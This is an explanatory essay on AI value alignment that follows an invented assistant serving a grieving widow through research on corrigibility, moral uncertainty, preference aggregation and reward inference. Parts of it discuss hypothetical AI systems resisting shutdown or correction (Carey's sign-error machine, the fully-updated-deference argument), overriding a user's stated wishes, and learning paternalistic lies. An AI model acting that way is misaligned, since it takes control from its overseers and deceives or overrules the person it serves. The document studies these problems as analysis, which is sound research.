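*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives a machine orders and sometimes gives the wrong one. A machine with a correct model that acts on its best estimate of the person's preferences does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order. The optimal machine is completely obedient only if the person is perfectly rational. The paper then considers machines whose models are incorrect.

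They then simulated a person whose preferences depend on ten features of each option, and gave the machine the wrong number of features. With extra, irrelevant features, the machine was too obedient but still did better than a blindly obedient one. With features missing, it was too disobedient and sometimes did worse than if it had followed orders.

For example, suppose an assistant measures only how much company Ruth gets. Staying in counts as 0, her sister's visit as 1 and the lunch club as 10, and the reward is some fixed multiple of that number. A positive multiple makes the lunch club best and a negative one makes staying in best, so no multiple makes her sister's visit best. When Ruth asks for the visit, the assistant must treat her request as a mistake, because it has no feature for being with someone who knew her husband.

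Milli and colleagues suggest that the machine obey for a trial period and count how often its model, fitted to a single order, would have led it to follow that order. An adequate model nearly always would, so if this one often doesn't, something is probably missing from it and the machine should go on obeying. In the simulations, this check recovered much of the loss. Milli and colleagues also found that a machine that picks the reward function that best fits the orders, with no prior, acts the same even if it misjudges how noisy the person is. The fully Bayesian machine, which is optimal when its model is right, doesn't have this protection.

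Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that checks like this depend on too many other things being right. In the main example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One time in ten, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. The faulty machine calculates that the risky action is always better, so it ignores every order to stop. In 5 per cent of all cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative, and the person would do better never to turn the machine on.

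An off switch changes nothing if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the sign error affects that decision too. Hard-coding the switch restores an average of 0.9, unless the machine can avoid situations where someone could press it. Rewarding the machine for shutting down makes it shut down when nothing is wrong.

Carey also has a counterexample to the trial period. Suppose Ruth's assistant puts warm refusals and unanswered messages in the same category. Ruth chooses a warm refusal every time, and the assistant predicts the category correctly every time. It passes the check, takes over, and leaves every invitation unanswered. Carey wants a small, separately verified module that can stop the machine even if everything else is wrong. This seems right for an off switch, but such a module wouldn't help determine which lunches Ruth needs.

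### Deference after learning

Another objection applies even without a programming error. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, describes a machine that thinks one of three utility functions is correct and that people know which. While pursuing the first, it sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It concludes that the first is wrong and gives each of the other two a probability of 50 per cent. Letting people take over may now be better than pursuing an average of the two, because people will pursue the right one. But the machine does better still if it avoids being switched off, learns from people which function is correct, and then pursues it.

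If the assistant could find out from Ruth's messages and sleep record whether lunches help her, it would book them only when they do. That is worth 6, while letting her decide is worth 6 − 10e, so it would rather investigate than defer unless she never makes mistakes. If the odds that lunches help are still 60 to 40 after it has used all the evidence, it will average over that uncertainty and book the lunch.

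The designer can't avoid this problem by making the machine believe that human behaviour is uninformative. The machine defers because it thinks people act on knowledge it lacks, and if they do, their behaviour must carry information about what they know.

One reply is that a machine which has correctly learned what is good for people no longer needs to defer to them. The objection then matters only if the machine has learned the wrong thing, so it is an objection to wrong priors and wrong human models. That seems correct but not very reassuring, since the theorems on planners and rewards show that even unlimited evidence may not correct these errors. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), on the dispute between Stuart Russell's research centre and its critics, gives the joking example of a machine that is sure people want a universe of paperclips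 and unsure only which colour they prefer. It would take advice about the colour but not about whether to make paperclips.

A second reply is that people change. The standard assistance game keeps θ fixed, but a widow's wishes may change within months. Her assistant would therefore always have more to learn, which gives it a continuing reason to pay attention to her, though not necessarily to obey her.

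A designer could also count being overruled as a harm in itself. If that harm subtracts 3 points, booking the lunch against Ruth's wishes is worth −1 instead of 2, and the assistant lets her decide until e reaches 0.6, when doing nothing becomes better. But someone has to choose that number, and the choice depends on the ethics of overruling people.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* concerns how to build a machine that doubts even the formula it uses to infer values from evidence. If the machine treats this doubt as one more uncertainty to average over, the original problem returns. Such humility is hard to specify for a machine, even though it is easy to recognise in a person.

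### When only the standard of good is in dispute

Suppose the assistant knows exactly what each course of action would do for Ruth, and is unsure only which outcome is best for her. Philosophers have studied a similar question under the name of moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. Their methods carry over to theories of what is good for a person. Invented scores for three options might look like this:

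| What is good for Ruth | Probability | Decline everything | Decline warmly and stay in touch | Accept the lunches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting what she wants | 40% | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Pleasure | 30% | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Friendship, wanted or not | 30% | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The simplest method is to follow the most probable theory and decline everything. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the answer depends on how one counts theories. If "getting what she wants" is split into two theories, one about present wants and one about informed wants, with 20 per cent each, neither is now the most probable. The method also ignores how much is at stake under the other theories.

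The most widely discussed alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying each theory's score for an option by the theory's probability and adding the results. This gives 6.1 for declining everything, 7.7 for declining warmly and 3.9 for accepting. The option with the highest total may be one that the most probable theory ranks second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a well-known medical case that makes this look sensible. A doctor can treat a skin complaint with one of three drugs. The first nearly cures it, and of the other two, one cures it completely and one kills the patient. If she can't tell those two apart, she should give the first drug, even though it is certainly not the best of the three.

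*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) explains that a machine can use this method directly, with the weighted sum of the theories' scores as its reward function. But the scores have no common unit. Multiplying the friendship row by ten changes nothing within that theory, yet it gives accepting the lunches the higher total, 30.9 to 26.6. A theory with a tiny probability could determine every decision if its scores were large enough. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) therefore defends the method only for theories whose scores are measurable and comparable.

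One could rescale the scores so that they vary by the same amount under each theory. Declining warmly then comes out best whatever units one starts with. But rescaling gives equal weight to a theory on which hardly anything is at stake, and adding or removing an option can change the ranking of the others. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* shows that methods that avoid comparing theories, including this one, can recommend a series of choices that is worse according to every theory. Makins's *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* proposes asking how much one would desire an option if a given theory were true. The answers then all measure the strength of one person's desires. An assistant could ask Ruth this, although she may find the question odd.

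The moral parliament uses bargaining to avoid comparing one theory's points with another's. Bostrom (2009) sketched the idea, and Newberry and Ord developed it. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate and vote, and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. If every delegate in Ruth's parliament voted for their favourite, the result would be a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of declining everything and a 30 per cent chance of each of the other two favourites. By their own scores, delegates for wants would value that lottery at 6.4, those for pleasure at 6.1 and those for friendship at 5.1. All of them would do better by agreeing to decline warmly. Compromise will not always be so easy, and the result can depend on the voting rules and on which options someone thinks to propose.

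Some disagreements may be impossible to measure on any scale. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for assistance games that need not rank every option by a single number. In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, van de Poel concludes that expected choiceworthiness is the wrong procedure for deciding whether to impose risks on other people, partly because the decision may be impossible to justify to them. Ruth could reasonably ask why a 30 per cent belief in someone else's theory of friendship should count against her own view of her life.

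### Coherent extrapolated volition

Instead of assigning probabilities to theories, a designer could ask what people themselves would conclude if they thought it through. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes giving a superintelligent machine the goal of acting on what humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together".

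Yudkowsky starts with one person, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In an obvious sense, Fred wants box B. Three things make other cases harder. *Distance* is how much explaining it would take before Fred agreed with the conclusion about what he wants. *Spread* is how unpredictable his wishes become as one extrapolates them. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't.

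Ruth's case might have all three. If she has forgotten that the wedding is in June, a one-sentence reminder would show her that she doesn't want to refuse it. Whether she will come to value lunches may depend on people she hasn't met yet. And she may always regret her choice, whether she goes or stays.

When the extrapolated wishes of different people conflict, Yudkowsky considers how strong and clear each wish is as well as how many people hold it. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humankind might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing something about. Where people's wishes depend on decisions they haven't made yet, the machine keeps their options open, and if the whole calculation becomes too chaotic, it stops instead of guessing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example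 of people who all want to avoid being killed by a machine but disagree about pizza toppings. The machine should prevent the killing and not interfere with the toppings. If humankind remained divided about whether mourners need company, the machine would presumably not interfere with Ruth's lunches either.

The procedure's main attraction is that people who disagree about human nature could accept it before anyone knows the result. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to measure it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the electron has a mass whatever the physicists think, while people's wishes may not converge on a single answer. Arbital concedes that people probably don't all share the same underlying moral questions.

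The terms of the definition also depend on values. To "know more", a person has to learn things in some order, and the order may affect what they end up wanting. Choosing which of someone's traits belong to the person they wish to be is like deciding which desires to exclude as products of anger or grief, and Thomson argued that the list of such desires has no end. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated people revise the procedure themselves, but programmers must first write the version that produces those people. That version would already have to separate what people value from how they err, and neither behaviour nor the brain readout Yudkowsky imagines is enough to do this without further assumptions.

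Malicious wishes are a danger if the machine settles conflicts by bargaining. In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with identifying the problem. Suppose that, if talks fail, a lottery picks one person to rule. If 1 per cent of people truly want to make everyone else suffer, and the suffering would be 100 times as bad as the best future is good, the 1 per cent chance that one of them rules cancels out the whole benefit of the chance that someone else does. They could demand almost anything in return for giving up their chance. The moral parliament's voting rule is a lottery of the same kind, so delegates for a malicious theory could exploit it in the same way. Yudkowsky adds that it probably wasn't a good idea for people of ordinary intelligence to attempt coherent extrapolated volition anyway.

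Yudkowsky also did not offer it as a guide for looking after a friend. Because people extrapolate badly and like to interfere in other people's lives, he thinks a helper should go no further than the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky expects different precautions to apply to a superintelligent machine, but Ruth's assistant, with its diary and its uncertain theory of grief, is much more like a friend trying to help. It could tell her that the wedding is in June and that the lunch club has kept her a place, and then send whatever answer she gives.

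## Combining the judgments of people who disagree

Whether an assistant mentions the lunch club to Ruth depends partly on its training. That training relies on raters who have never met her and who disagree about what mourners need. Developers usually train one reward model on all the ratings, so training resolves the raters' disagreements even if nobody has decided how it should.

### What one reward model learns from divided raters

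Suppose raters compare three ways of treating someone in Ruth's position:

- A: decline every invitation and leave her alone.
- B: decline warmly and stay in touch.
- C: accept invitations for her and urge her to go.

Of every 100 raters, 55 think mourners need peace, and they prefer A to B and B to C. The other 45 think mourners need company, and they prefer B to C and C to A. The raters compare each pair equally often.

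| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

Most raters prefer A to both B and C, but the reward model gives B the highest reward. Training adjusts the rewards until the Bradley-Terry model correctly predicts each reply's average win rate, which here gives rewards of about 0.99 for A, 1.52 for B and 0 for C. Those rewards imply that 63 per cent of raters prefer B to A, when only 45 per cent do. No three rewards can reproduce the results of all three comparisons, and B's reward is raised because every rater prefers B to C.

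Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this happens in general. They use the term *hidden context* for any fact that affects people's ratings but is missing from the data, such as what each rater here believes about grief. If raters see all pairs equally often, standard preference learning ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate. Borda count can reject an option that would beat every other one head to head, as it does with A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes more broadly that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for making collective decisions.

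B is a reasonable answer, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 raters put A last. But B wins only because C is in the comparison, even though nobody ranks C first. Without C, A wins by 55 to 45. If C had been a curt version of A that everyone thought slightly worse than A, A would have averaged 0.775 and B 0.45. How the assistant treats mourners can therefore depend on which replies somebody happened to include.

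Raters can also gain by lying. If more than 35 of the 55 who favour peace pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall below A's. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule creates this incentive. Such lies are probably harder to plan in AI training than in an election, because a language model can produce endless different replies and the model itself changes as the ratings come in.

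### How strongly people feel

The rankings don't show how much worse than A the raters who favour peace consider B. They may think B is nearly as good, or that it is a serious intrusion.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an AI adviser for college applicants. The developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so the adviser learns to leave the grant out. This saves the majority a little reading but may keep poorer students from working out how to pay for college. They also prove that no method can always recover people's average utility from comparisons alone, however many it has. The ranking by average utility is still correct if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option. Disagreement about grief doesn't affect the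 options equally, since it divides people sharply over A and hardly at all over B.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much a method can lose in this way. Every user gets some utility between 0 and 1 from each reply. The *distortion* of a method is the best average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

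(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

where β is again the reliability of people's choices. The bound is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5. It rises with β because perfectly reliable choices reveal only which option someone prefers, while hesitation reveals that the options are close.

The proof uses a small group with an intense preference. Suppose β is 5 and one mourner in five badly needs a weekly visit. For them, the visit is worth 1 and every other reply is worth 0. For everyone else, the visit is worth 0 and each other reply is worth 0.1. On average the visit is worth 0.2 and each alternative only 0.08. Yet the visit wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the minority choose it nearly every time while the majority choose against it only 62 per cent of the time. The alternatives also tie with one another, so the data look the same whichever reply is the valuable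 one.

The distortion of standard reinforcement learning from human feedback can approach twice this bound when β is large, and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can make the distortion grow exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the bound. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons.

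A method with a better worst-case guarantee can still give a worse answer in a particular case. Nash learning would choose A for Ruth because A wins both of its contests. But if the raters who favour peace think B is nearly as good, and the others think A is cruel, the Borda rule's choice of B gives the higher average. The theory also doesn't fully match Ruth's situation, because Gölz and colleagues assume that users judge replies meant for themselves, while most people who rate a reply to a widow won't be affected by it.

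### Learning the spread of opinion

One remedy is to learn how far raters disagree about each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In its simplest form, each reply gets a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ in place of a single reward, and training makes this quantity small:

−log Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Reply 1 is the one the rater preferred, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A reply that some raters love and others hate gets a large σ. In Ruth's case, A would have a wide curve and B a narrow one.

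They tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs of replies for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. When they trained the reward model on both halves together, without labelling which was which, the text of the replies explained 53 per cent of the variation in reward, compared with 89 and 77 per cent when they trained on each half separately. The method had therefore detected that something was missing from the combined data.

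They also tried ranking replies by the bottom 1 per cent of the curve instead of the average, to avoid replies that might be very bad by someone's standard. The test used prompts that trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. The best model using the cautious ranking did so 13 per cent of the time, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. When they ranked replies by the average, the distributional models preferred harmful answers slightly more often than the standard one.

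Caution makes sense when a reply might help somebody build a weapon, but it makes less sense for Ruth, because it penalises any reply that divides people, and she may need one of those. A wide curve also doesn't show whether raters disagree about Ruth, about grief in general or about what makes a life go well. The method treats the reward of each reply as a separate draw, so it doesn't record that the raters who dislike A are the ones who can tolerate C.

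### Different answers for different people

If a system can tell which users want quiet and which want company, it doesn't have to give them all the same reply. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for groups that overlap. The same person may be a widow, a churchgoer and a new user at once, but she can receive only one reply. Training a model for every combination of groups would split the data too finely, since 20 groups have about a million combinations. The method instead trains one policy that takes a user's groups into account. It aims to ensure that within each group, no fixed mix of replies would have much advantage over the policy's replies.

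They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method needs only slightly more data as the number of groups grows, but much more when a group is small. For equal accuracy, a group that makes up 1 per cent of users needs about 100 times as many comparisons in total as the whole population would.

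The developer must also choose groups whose membership reveals something about what people prefer. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite, distortion in that group can approach 1, which means no loss. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the guarantee can't improve on the earlier bound if membership reveals nothing. The surveys suggest that "widowed" is a weak category for predicting how someone's life is going. "Bereaved in the last three months" might do better, but someone would have to identify that category first. People also know which coffee they liked, but new mourners may not know what will help them.

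One could go further and model each person separately. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that this may cause *value lock-in*, in which an assistant holds people to values they would otherwise have outgrown. In their mathematical model, the assistant's estimate M follows the user's values V with a delay, and the assistant pulls those values back towards its estimate by α(M − V).

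Suppose Ruth's wish for company drops to 2 out of 10 after a funeral, though a 6 would later suit her circumstances better. Each month she moves a fifth of the way from her current value towards 6. Her assistant, whose estimate of that value also starts at 2, pulls her back by three tenths of the gap between her value and its estimate, and corrects the estimate by a tenth of the gap. After six months she is at 3.8, compared with 5.0 without the assistant. These figures are invented, and Tomašev and colleagues studied equations and simulations, not real users. But an assistant could mistake a change caused by bereavement for a lasting one, and in the model, updating its estimate faster reduces this problem.

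Where everyone must get the same treatment, a developer can protect whichever group does worst by choosing the option with the highest minimum score. Suppose people who favour peace score A, B and C at 10, 7 and 0, and people who favour company score them at 2, 10 and 6. The rule picks B, whose lowest score is 7, however large either group is. If a third group, one user in a hundred, finds any contact unbearable and scores B at 1, the rule picks A for everybody, because A's lowest score is 2. The rule also needs scores that mean the same thing for different people, which comparisons between options don't provide.

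Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a less drastic way to favour those with most at stake, which is to recruit raters from the people a bad reply would hurt. They note that these people also tend to know more about the harm. Bereaved people, for example, would rate replies to mourners. This seems a clear improvement, although someone two months after a death may give very different answers from someone five years after.

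### Data that show who disagreed

All these methods need more information than which reply people preferred. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare three public datasets: the Anthropic dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, PRISM, and their own, Community Alignment.

| | Anthropic's dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
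| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Separates answers by rater | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons by a typical rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Collecting several answers from each person helps with the problem that Gölz and colleagues identified, because a clever method could notice that the same minority keeps choosing the same kind of reply. But Gölz and colleagues also prove that many respectable voting rules, including Borda, would still miss this pattern. Having ten or more raters for one prompt lets researchers measure directly how divided people are about it. Community Alignment also records the rater's reason for their choice in 44 per cent of comparisons. These reasons could be the most useful part of the data for disagreements about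 needs, since they can show whether two raters differ about the facts of grief or about what matters.

Zhang and colleagues found a more basic fault in earlier datasets: the replies were too alike. In their example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model that writes the candidate replies produces only secular ones, collecting more ratings won't reveal this difference.

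Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday prompts. The replies leaned towards traditional or secular values, or towards security or self-expression. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the English replies of the 21 language models tested leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. A set of four replies from one model included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time on average.

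When the researchers asked one model to write four replies representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60 per cent. They then trained models to favour particular values. Models trained on the original PRISM replies beat untrained ones little more often than chance, while those trained on the more varied replies won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. An AI judge, which was not perfectly accurate, picked the winners. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be less uniform.

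Even with better data, a developer still has to decide what to do with the disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works and sorts their aims into three kinds. A system can present a range of reasonable views, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. The first kind of system would tell Ruth that some people recover best alone and others among friends. The second could follow her church's customs of mourning, for example. The third would leave a random 55 per cent of mourners alone and keep in touch with the other 45 per cent, which might be right for a simulated opinion poll but would be a poor way to look after someone.

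*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) pursues the second aim. It proposes that language models have already learned the value profiles of many populations from their training text, and that searching for the most coherent set of answers for a given kind of person can recover such a profile without new ratings. This could help with mourning customs that few raters know. But the profile would still describe what is typical of a group, and Ruth may not be typical.

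### When averaging serves neither side

Some disagreements about needs have no sensible compromise. Half the raters might believe a new mourner needs a month of complete quiet, while the other half believe she needs close company every day. A short call every few days would break the quiet without providing much company.

| | If mourners need quiet | If mourners need company |
|---|---|---|
| Complete quiet | 10 | 0 |
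| A short call every few days | 2 | 2 |
| Company every day | 0 | 10 |

A system that averaged the amount of contact people recommend would choose the calls, which are poor under both theories. Averaging the scores avoids this, since quiet and company each average 5 and the calls only 2. But comparisons don't include the scores. Raters on both sides might well rank the calls second, as the closest option to their first choice, and all three options would then tie under the Borda rule. If two raters in 100 then moved the calls to first place, the calls would win.

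The best-known theoretical argument for adding up preferences is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It shows that if every person and the machine obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, then the machine's utility function must be a weighted sum of the people's utility functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people often can't rank their options completely, and that nobody has shown how to compare one person's utility with another's. They also note that the theorem requires everyone to hold the same beliefs. That condition fails here, because raters who disagree about mourners mostly disagree about how company affects them.

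### Agreeing on conduct

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards for its social role, negotiated by the people it affects, instead of with preferences. They point out that raters already apply something like these standards. Developers rarely ask raters what they personally enjoy, and more often ask whether a reply is helpful or harmless, which is a judgment about how well an assistant does its job.

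By their account, a good assistant admits that it may not know what someone values. It recognises that some choices are hard and helps the person decide without pretending to know which option is best. It also allows people's values to change without steering the change.

People who disagree about grief could accept much of this. Even without a shared theory of mourning, they might agree that an assistant should send Ruth's refusals politely, ask her again after six weeks, and not contact her sister behind her back. This approach also avoids the problem with the short calls, because the parties can see what a compromise would do and refuse it.

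If negotiations fail, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest asking what people would have agreed to, or letting each party run its own system where this does little harm to others. The second option mostly fits Ruth's diary. But people can agree on the wording of a rule and still disagree about what it means. Everybody might sign a rule that an assistant should "respect the user's real interests", and then apply it to Ruth in opposite ways. And if her assistant follows her own standards, we again have to ask whether grief has distorted them.

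### Combining reasons

Preferences also don't show why people hold them, as *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues. Someone who puts a career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Written principles have the opposite weakness, because people can write anything as a principle, including a slogan.

Their alternative is *thick models of value*, which are structured descriptions of what a person cares about, why, and how one value supports another. Such a model could record whether Ruth stays in out of loyalty to her husband or because she thinks nobody wants her. A developer could then treat two identical refusals differently. However, a rule about which motives count as values is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation can't supply assumptions of this kind. Edelman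 and colleagues also concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

The most developed example is the *moral graph*, which Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman introduced in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*. They object to averaging because people's values suit the situations they live in and improve as people learn, and an average throws both away. Their procedure has three steps:

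1. A chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult request and asks what they would pay attention to in answering it. It writes the result on a "values card".
2. Participants read short stories in which somebody moves from one value to another, and say whether the person became wiser.
3. If most participants say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. An algorithm that search engines use to rank web pages then finds the values to which the arrows lead.

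A representative sample of 500 Americans tried it on three requests, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refused to do homework, and someone asking about weapons at the Capitol riot. They produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows between them. Eighty-nine per cent of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought the result fair even if others had not judged their value the wisest. In the abortion case, a value from a woman who had faced that decision herself rose towards the top as more people took part, whereas it would have slipped slightly under simple vote counting.

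For Ruth, one card might describe protecting a mourner's peace, and another doing so while leaving a door open. If people who favour peace agree that the second card keeps what mattered in the first, B wins because they accept the reasons for it, which is a much better basis than C being on a list.

The test has a serious weakness, though, because GPT-4 wrote the stories with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants therefore read a case for the arrow and none against it. Feeling well represented also doesn't show that the values are good. When participants couldn't reconcile two values, about 4 per cent of the time, the graph left the conflict out and the AI system would use its own discretion. This may happen more often with disagreements about needs, because a person who thinks Ruth's commitment to a year of mourning should outweigh her risk of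 isolation need not regard the opposite view as either wiser or less wise.

These proposals also share many of their authors, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What to keep out of the vote

Even a majority with wise values can be wrong about what isolation does to people. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) want developers to settle some matters without consulting preferences. People say they want accurate and honest machines, but in the moment they reward flattery and agreement. Kazeev and Phan would therefore train AI systems for competence, within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let people's different values decide only what remains. They argue, against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, that a negotiation between people with bad values may produce bad standards.

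Applied to grief, the accuracy limit separates a question of fact from a question of values, which ratings mix together. Whether most mourners who withdraw come back on their own is a matter for research, and a system should not learn the answer from how many raters believe it. Relying on research, if it exists, would resolve some of the disagreement between raters who favour peace and those who favour company, but not all of it. Kazeev and Phan judge competence by results, but the user's own goal determines which results count, and where that goal is in dispute they leave room for legitimate differences in values. Ruth's stated goal is to be left alone, so by that standard a competent assistant might decline everything on her behalf.

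Kazeev and Phan also identify a danger in rewarding results, which they call the "paternalism loophole". A system that learns what improves people's lives will learn that some lies do. If Ruth's assistant told her that the lunch club was about to close without her, she might go, enjoy herself and keep going, and her outcome would count in favour of the lie. They therefore require the assistant to be honest, whatever the benefit of lying. It could still choose which true things to mention first, as a tactful doctor would.

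## Experiments on how accurately machines infer preferences and needs

Researchers can't directly score an assistant's guess about Ruth, because nobody knows the right answer. Experimenters have used various substitutes for it, so a high score means different things in different experiments. Some invent the person, so they know the reward function. Others ask people what they think of a news feed or a description of themselves, or check what medical guidance recommends for a patient.

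### Invented people with known rewards

In the early experiments, from 2015 to 2022, researchers usually simulated the person with a computer program that had a reward function and a bias. A second program had to infer the reward from the first one's choices. This work is old for the field, but the difficulties it found remain.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman studied false beliefs and temptation in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would wait from day 30 to day 31 for the extra $10. Hyperbolic discounting reproduces this pattern by dividing the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, which is less than $100 today. But $110 on day 31 is worth about $3.40 now, which is more than the $3.20 that $100 on day 30 is worth.

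In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The researchers' program accounts for tastes, beliefs, random error and weakness for temptation together. Given data on someone who ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, it gave a 59 per cent probability that this person preferred the café. A program that could not represent temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

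Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with other people's opinions. Of 50 judges who saw the same three episodes, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café, so the judges were about as unsure as the program. Evans and colleagues call for standards other than human judgment. These are needed more for someone like Ruth, because people probably disagree more about mourning than about lunch.

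A designer may also account for the wrong bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student's bias is over-optimism, but a system that assumes short-sightedness might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

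Shah and colleagues therefore tried to train a neural network to learn the planner from data. Their simulated people moved around mazes with rewards on seven squares. Some of these people were short-sighted, easily tempted, overconfident or underconfident, and half of them also made random errors. The researchers scored each inference by how much reward a machine would collect for the person by acting on it, as a percentage of the maximum.

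Averaged over all the simulated people, a machine that assumed perfect choices scored 67 per cent and one that assumed the Boltzmann model scored 80. The learned planners scored 86 and 90. One began as a planner for someone who chooses perfectly, and the other first saw 7,000 mazes with the rewards revealed. Without either of these aids, the score fell to about 3 per cent, as one would expect from the theorem that behaviour alone cannot separate a planner from a reward.

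The results for simulated people who really did choose perfectly are the most instructive:

| Machine's planner | Possible reward collected | Choices predicted in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation, assuming good choices | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned, starting from perfect choice | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The machine that best predicted the person's choices was useless at serving the person. The most helpful machine made the least accurate predictions, perhaps partly because a maze often offers several equally good moves. So an assistant that correctly predicts Ruth's next ten replies has not shown that it knows what she values. Exact calculation did not work in every case, though, and scored 9 per cent when the person made random errors but was otherwise rational.

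Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, investigate how much a slightly wrong human model matters in practice. Like the theorems on misspecification, their worst case shows that a tiny error can ruin the inference. But it requires a person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the actions the machine happens to observe. They prove a kinder result for people whose choices respond to their rewards in a regular way. Roughly, as a reward rises, an option that has become less attractive must never become more attractive again. Then

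average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the human model,

where c is larger when choices point more sharply to one reward function. Improving the human model then lowers this ceiling on the error.

Hong and colleagues tested this in a computer game about landing a spacecraft, where the machine had to infer the position of the landing pad. Ten people played, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the machine's model of people was made more like these players, the inferred position became more accurate, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging, but the machine had to infer only one number, and everyone agreed on what a good landing was.

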